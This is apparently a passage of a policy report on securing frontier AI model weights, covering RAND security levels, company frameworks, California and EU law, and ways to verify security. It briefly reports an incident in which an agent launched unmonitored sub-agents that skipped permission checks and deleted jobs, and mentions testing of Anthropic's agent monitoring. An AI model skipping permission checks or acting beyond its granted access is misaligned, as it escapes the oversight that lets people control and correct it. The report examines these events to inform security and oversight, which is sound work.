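*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on 10 November 2026, which states that the company has met the automated-research threshold in its new policy. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in Anthropic's private report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of double. When the difference is this small, much can depend on how a company interprets its own data.

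Under version 2.2, dramatic acceleration would have called for at least ASL-4 security, designed to protect against states. The two versions define such acceleration differently, so the same evidence might not have counted under 2.2. Version 3.4 instead commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, better testing of its safeguards, and reports on all of this with outside review. SL4 is still a recommendation. Anthropic could have a duty to delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had strong safety measures that Anthropic had yet to match. According to the filing, as Zinner quotes it, the company is still "evaluating the implications".

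Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of its planned security improvements by 1 July 2027, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that it does not treat as hard commitments. In the same document, Anthropic says it is plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate top-tier research as soon as early 2027. The models that most need the security could therefore exist months before the main security goal is due.

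Another goal was to try out extreme security. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity, though without matching physical security. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. This is progress towards the arrangements RAND describes, but it does not commit Anthropic to a date for SL4.

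A company can also do more than its framework demands. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay a new model's release and limit its use by staff. *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks to training. Johnson gives the reasons as misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, such as hacking, not the theft of weights. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps that he hopes to formalise. Version 3.4 expressly allows Anthropic to take such steps but did not require them.

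### Other companies

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework came closest to using RAND's scale directly, recommending levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on the threshold. The other frameworks in the table also date from 2025, and anyone judging a particular model should look for the version in force when the company trained it.

| Company | Level or attacker | Trigger | Stage | Kind | If it falls short |
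|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4 (2025) | Dangerous misuse; automated AI research | Before further development, for misuse thresholds (2026) | Recommended levels; security as a condition of development | No further development past a misuse threshold |
| OpenAI | Its own "High" standard | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattack or AI self-improvement | Before deployment at High; during development too at Critical | Commitment, adjustable if a rival releases a risky system without safeguards | Halt development at Critical until adequate standards exist |
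| Meta | Hacking and theft, with no level | "High" or "Critical" risk | Development | Commitment, limited at Critical to what is feasible and commercially practicable | No release at High; stop development at Critical |
| xAI | A "motivated non-state actor" | No specific threshold for security | No specific stage | Description of its practice | No specific remedy |
| Microsoft | Measures scaled to the risk | "High" or "Critical" ability in weapons, cyberattack or autonomy | Development and deployment | Commitment | Pause until it can reduce the risk |

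Frameworks that are strong on one question are often weak on another. xAI names an attacker, which gives outsiders something to test, but does not tie its promise to a threshold or a remedy. Microsoft promises to pause but names no attacker, so it is difficult to say when its security has become inadequate. Google sets specific levels but also accepts security that only matches what other developers apply to similar models.

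Stein-Perlman argued in 2025 that companies' security plans lacked the detail to be credible. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view of the frameworks as a whole in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the median score was 18 per cent. Almost none of the companies specified the capability thresholds at which they would pause development. Anthropic has since published more detail about its near-term security work, which partly answers Stein-Perlman's criticism, but it has become less specific about when it would pause.

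### What the law adds

European and Californian rules both reach weights before release, and neither prescribes a RAND level.

Companies may sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to protect any model that poses systemic risk throughout its life, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. They must set a "security goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, but the code otherwise largely leaves the choice of attackers to each company. It exempts models that are less capable than one that anybody can download.

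California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure *unreleased* weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty. This gives its written commitments legal force, but a developer can limit its exposure to these penalties by committing to less.

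The law may also enforce a different document from the one critics read. Anthropic addresses SB 53 through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of the law. SB 53 also treats the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would count the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as an incident in itself.

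## How to tell whether a company has reached a level

A company that names a security level in its framework still has to show that it has reached that level. RAND's benchmarks are of limited help because they estimate the minimum a company needs and are not a certification scheme. Counting the measures a company has implemented isn't enough either, because strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company could implement 160 of RAND's 167 measures and still have weights that are easy to steal if the other seven were the ones protecting a backup copy.

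Companies also keep much of their security private, sometimes for good reason, since a decoy file is useless once thieves know about it. Outsiders are left with four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest: the company's own statements, outside scores of what it has disclosed, reviews by outsiders who have not seen its systems, and tests by outsiders it allows to attack those systems. A lack of publicly known breaches adds little, because most advanced state attacks never become public.

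### Company statements

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it published an account of them that mentions more than 100 new security controls. The company had planned for six kinds of attack: on employees' devices, on suppliers, on offices and people, on cloud services, by users expanding their limited access, and by removing data. It did not plan for attackers its policy had already excluded, chiefly "sophisticated" insiders and states that target the company specifically.

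The account is detailed enough to show what an outsider would still have to ask.

| What Anthropic reported in May 2025 | What an outsider would still need to know |
|---|---|
| "Preliminary" limits on data leaving the systems that hold weights | The cap and the size of the model |
| Access to weights only with a physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, for a limited time | How many people can ask, and how often the second person refuses |
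| Only approved software runs on company devices | Which devices and users are exempt |
| 5.2 per cent of employees in security and "security-adjacent" roles | How many of them protect weights |
| Audits, penetration tests and simulated attacks | How close the testers came to the weights |

Anthropic conceded some of this. It expected the limits on outgoing data to become low enough "over time" to make theft before detection very difficult, which means they were not yet that low. It also planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. The company cited general certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which show that an auditor has examined how a company manages its security, but not which class of attacker it can stop.

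Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has an appendix on weight security. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, Anthropic still places sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain new zero-days out of scope, and says that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard of defending against them. The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval and hourly renewal of powerful cloud logins. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so a reader cannot safely take any of the ten at face value.

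Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to get harder. New computing sites give thieves more places to attack, and some providers have weaker security than others. Better models help attackers faster than defenders can improve. As the company makes distillation and anonymous access more difficult, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

Security levels also matter for models that the public never sees, which can be stronger than anything on sale. The August report disclosed an unreleased "Model 2". Anthropic told Axios that it was one of many exploratory versions that the company trains and tests without intending to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and criticises Anthropic for still taking only ASL-3 precautions,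 which are designed mainly to stop criminals.

OpenAI's public position is harder to test. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the company as saying that it treats protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA and put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and an FBI veteran runs its corporate security. These are sensible precautions against spies, but OpenAI doesn't name any attacker it can stop, so no evidence could show its statement to be wrong. Google's 2025 framework recommended RAND levels, which is different from reporting that Google has reached one. Anthropic's statements are the most useful of the three because the company identifies who could probably get past its security.

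Even a candid company can be mistaken about its own controls. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections of May 2025 also included filters against biological misuse. According to rud.is, all traffic from the outside firms that supply human feedback ran without the blocking filters from that month until April 2026. The lapse covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody reviewed that traffic at the time. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The lapse did not involve weights, but a control on weights could also fail without the company noticing.

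### Scores for disclosure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Three of these concern model weights: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for them, has a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

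The sixteen companies scored 17 per cent on average for weight security, against 53 per cent for the commitments as a whole. Eleven of them, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, scored zero. Each company could earn three points, one per question, so an average of 17 per cent means that together they earned eight of 48 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight, out of a possible fifteen for those five companies.

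The scores measure how much companies disclosed about their security rather than how secure they were. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a zero whenever their search found too little evidence. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and one with mediocre practices might score full marks for describing them. The companies had not promised to publish this information, and some of the 16 hardly develop models. Anthropic's ASL-3 report came out after the cut-off date, so the scores don't take it into account.

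So a zero means that the public had no basis for believing that the company had kept its promise. It isn't evidence that the weights were easy to steal. Wang and colleagues accept that there can be security reasons for secrecy, but argue that companies could probably disclose more without weakening their security. Several of the questions in the table above seem to support this. For example, knowing how many people can copy the weights is of little use to a thief.

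### Reviews from outside

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, says the claim came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the story.

Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what it would take to stop a state like China. She said they need isolation from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers and less access for staff, all of which could slow the development of models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security does not match how they talk about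 risk, and that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

Anthropic disputed how the story described the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precision of the result, because the difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 depends on things an outsider can't see, such as the exceptions to a rule about copying weights.

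The reply is a much weaker objection to the general conclusion. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, but Anthropic doesn't claim to protect against the insiders with the best access, though it may well have several of the measures SL3 requires against them, including two-person approval. It also doesn't claim to stop targeted state operations, which SL4 is meant to stop. The reply would carry more weight if the assessments had rated Anthropic lower than its own statements imply.

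An outside reviewer can rule out a level more easily than confirm one. Former employees may tell the reviewer that an essential measure is missing, and one gap can be enough to rule out a level. Confirming a level requires checking every route to the weights, which nobody can do from outside. The reported assessments are therefore reasonable evidence that neither company has reached SL4, but poor evidence that either has fully reached SL3.

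### What break-ins show

An actual intrusion can be better evidence of a company's security level than a review, depending on what the intruder reached. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) described how three researchers in India from Hacktron, a small security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI. It is unclear whether they came near any weights. Unless they did, the case is better evidence of OpenAI's outer defences than of its security level.

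An earlier intrusion shows why the distinction matters. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging early in 2023 and took details of how its technology was designed, but not a model. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the intruder never reached the machines where OpenAI develops and keeps its models.

The Hacktron case also suggests that a company could drop a level without changing its defences. RAND describes its attackers by people, time and money, and the three Hacktron researchers would fall somewhere between OC2 (one professional) and OC3 (ten). If a capable model lets three people do what ten did in 2024, defences that were good enough for SL3 then may not be good enough now. An assessment against the 2024 benchmarks should therefore come with a fresh judgement of what each class of attacker can do.

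### Tests from inside

The best evidence comes from testers whom the company authorizes to try to steal the weights. They should start from several positions, such as an ordinary staff login, a researcher's laptop or a supplier's server, and report how far they got from each. Testers who start only from the public internet may be stopped at the first barrier and never test the defenses behind it, where the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop begin.

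An incident in Anthropic's August report shows how much an insider's starting point matters. An employee whose AI use the company did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to launch other unmonitored agents that skipped permission checks. Anthropic noticed only because one of these agents deleted many jobs, apparently by mistake. A thief who copied files and deleted nothing might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

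Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that outside penetration testers simulate attacks on it, and that earlier outside audits had produced important suggestions for improving the design of its ASL-3 controls. It did not report how far the testers got, the detail an outsider would most like to know.

Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents has had a more informative test. According to rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. A comparable statement about weight security would give how long the test lasted, what access the testers had, what they found and what remained unfixed.

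A company can also let outside reviewers read material it withholds from the public. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR drew on five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate which of its conclusions depended on this evidence. The same arrangement would let a reviewer read the redacted caveats on Anthropic's ten controls. A test would still be needed, because a reviewer who relies on a company's documents can repeat the company's mistakes.

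### Checklists and odds

Testers also need to know what counts as reaching a level. One objection to security levels in general is that they equate security with enforcing a policy. A company may follow every rule on the list and still lose its weights to a method the list's writers did not foresee. A more practical worry is that RAND's benchmarks expressly allow substitutes, and organisations that find a measure too burdensome sometimes adopt a much weaker one and treat it as equivalent.

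One proposal would instead define SL5 by the odds that theft would fail. A system would qualify if a top-priority state effort to steal the weights had an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. This definition states the aim directly, and a company couldn't meet it with paperwork alone. It also shows how much risk remains at the highest level. If three states each made such an effort, and their chances were independent, the probability that all three would fail would be between 51 per cent (0.8 cubed) and 73 per cent (0.9 cubed). Some sceptics doubt that any measures, including RAND's, could achieve those odds against even one such effort while the weights are in use.

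But nobody could measure these odds. Testers would need 14 failed attempts in a row to be 95 per cent confident that an attack succeeds no more than one time in five, because a system that attackers beat 20 per cent of the time would survive 14 attempts only about 4 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power of 14). For a limit of one in ten, they would need 29 failed attempts in a row.

An OC5 operation may cost up to $1 billion, so 14 of them could cost up to $14 billion and take years. OC3 operations cost up to $1 million each, so a large AI company could afford 14. Even these would give only a rough figure, because the testers could not threaten employees as real criminals might. The company would also repair flaws between attempts, so each would face a slightly different system.

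A checklist and stated odds are more useful together than either is alone. A checklist can show that a company lacks something essential, and it costs far less to apply than a simulated state operation. A company that states its odds of stopping an attack has to explain why its measures, including any substitutes for those on the checklist, should be enough. At SL3, repeated tests can supply part of that explanation. At SL5, the explanation will rest on expert judgement, so a company that quotes a figure such as 85 per cent should say whose judgement it is and which attacks the experts considered.

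### What a credible check would need

A later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven US compliance schemes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It found that a successful scheme needs a capable organisation to run it, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Where one of these is weak, fewer companies comply and security gaps are more common.

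They then outlined four options for AI developers.

| Option | How it checks | Whom it covers | Security, in RAND's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Inspections, audits, government penetration tests, incident and quarterly risk reports, protection for whistleblowers | All developers of high-risk models | High, with state attackers in view |
| Authorisation for federal use | Outside audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Developers that want federal business | Medium |
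| Industry certification | Outside audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No common check; wider access to government penetration tests and staff vetting | Developers that choose to take part | Low |

For a claim of SL3, a competent private auditor with full access might be enough. SL4 and SL5 concern what states can do, and much of the knowledge about that is secret. Government testers are more likely to have it, which is a good argument for the first option at those levels. Rosen makes the related point that companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and government expertise. But Mitch and colleagues expect the first option to burden industry most, and they think the choice should depend mainly on how serious one believes the risks are. A company need not wait for a law, because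 under the fourth option it could voluntarily have government testers attack its systems and publish the outcome.

If a commitment applies from training onward, the timing of checks also matters. An annual audit may miss a cluster that the company starts using a month later. Under the government-enforced option, the developer first registers its model and submits a security plan, and review and inspection follow. If registration came before the training run, inspectors could examine the cluster before it held valuable weights. They would need a list of every place where copies of the weights will exist, including copies saved during training and any held by cloud partners, and they would have to return when that list changed.

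A public summary could give the result without revealing how to break in. To be useful, it would name the model, the date, the class of attacker and the testers' starting access, then state whether the testers reached the weights and how many exceptions remained open. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify in advance what evidence would show that a company has met it.

The company should also decide in advance what happens if the testers succeed. The government-enforced option allows for corrective plans, rising penalties and suspension of operations. Suspending operations during training would stop the company from creating a more dangerous model on an insecure cluster. The company would still need to move, lock away or delete the copies of the weights already saved there.
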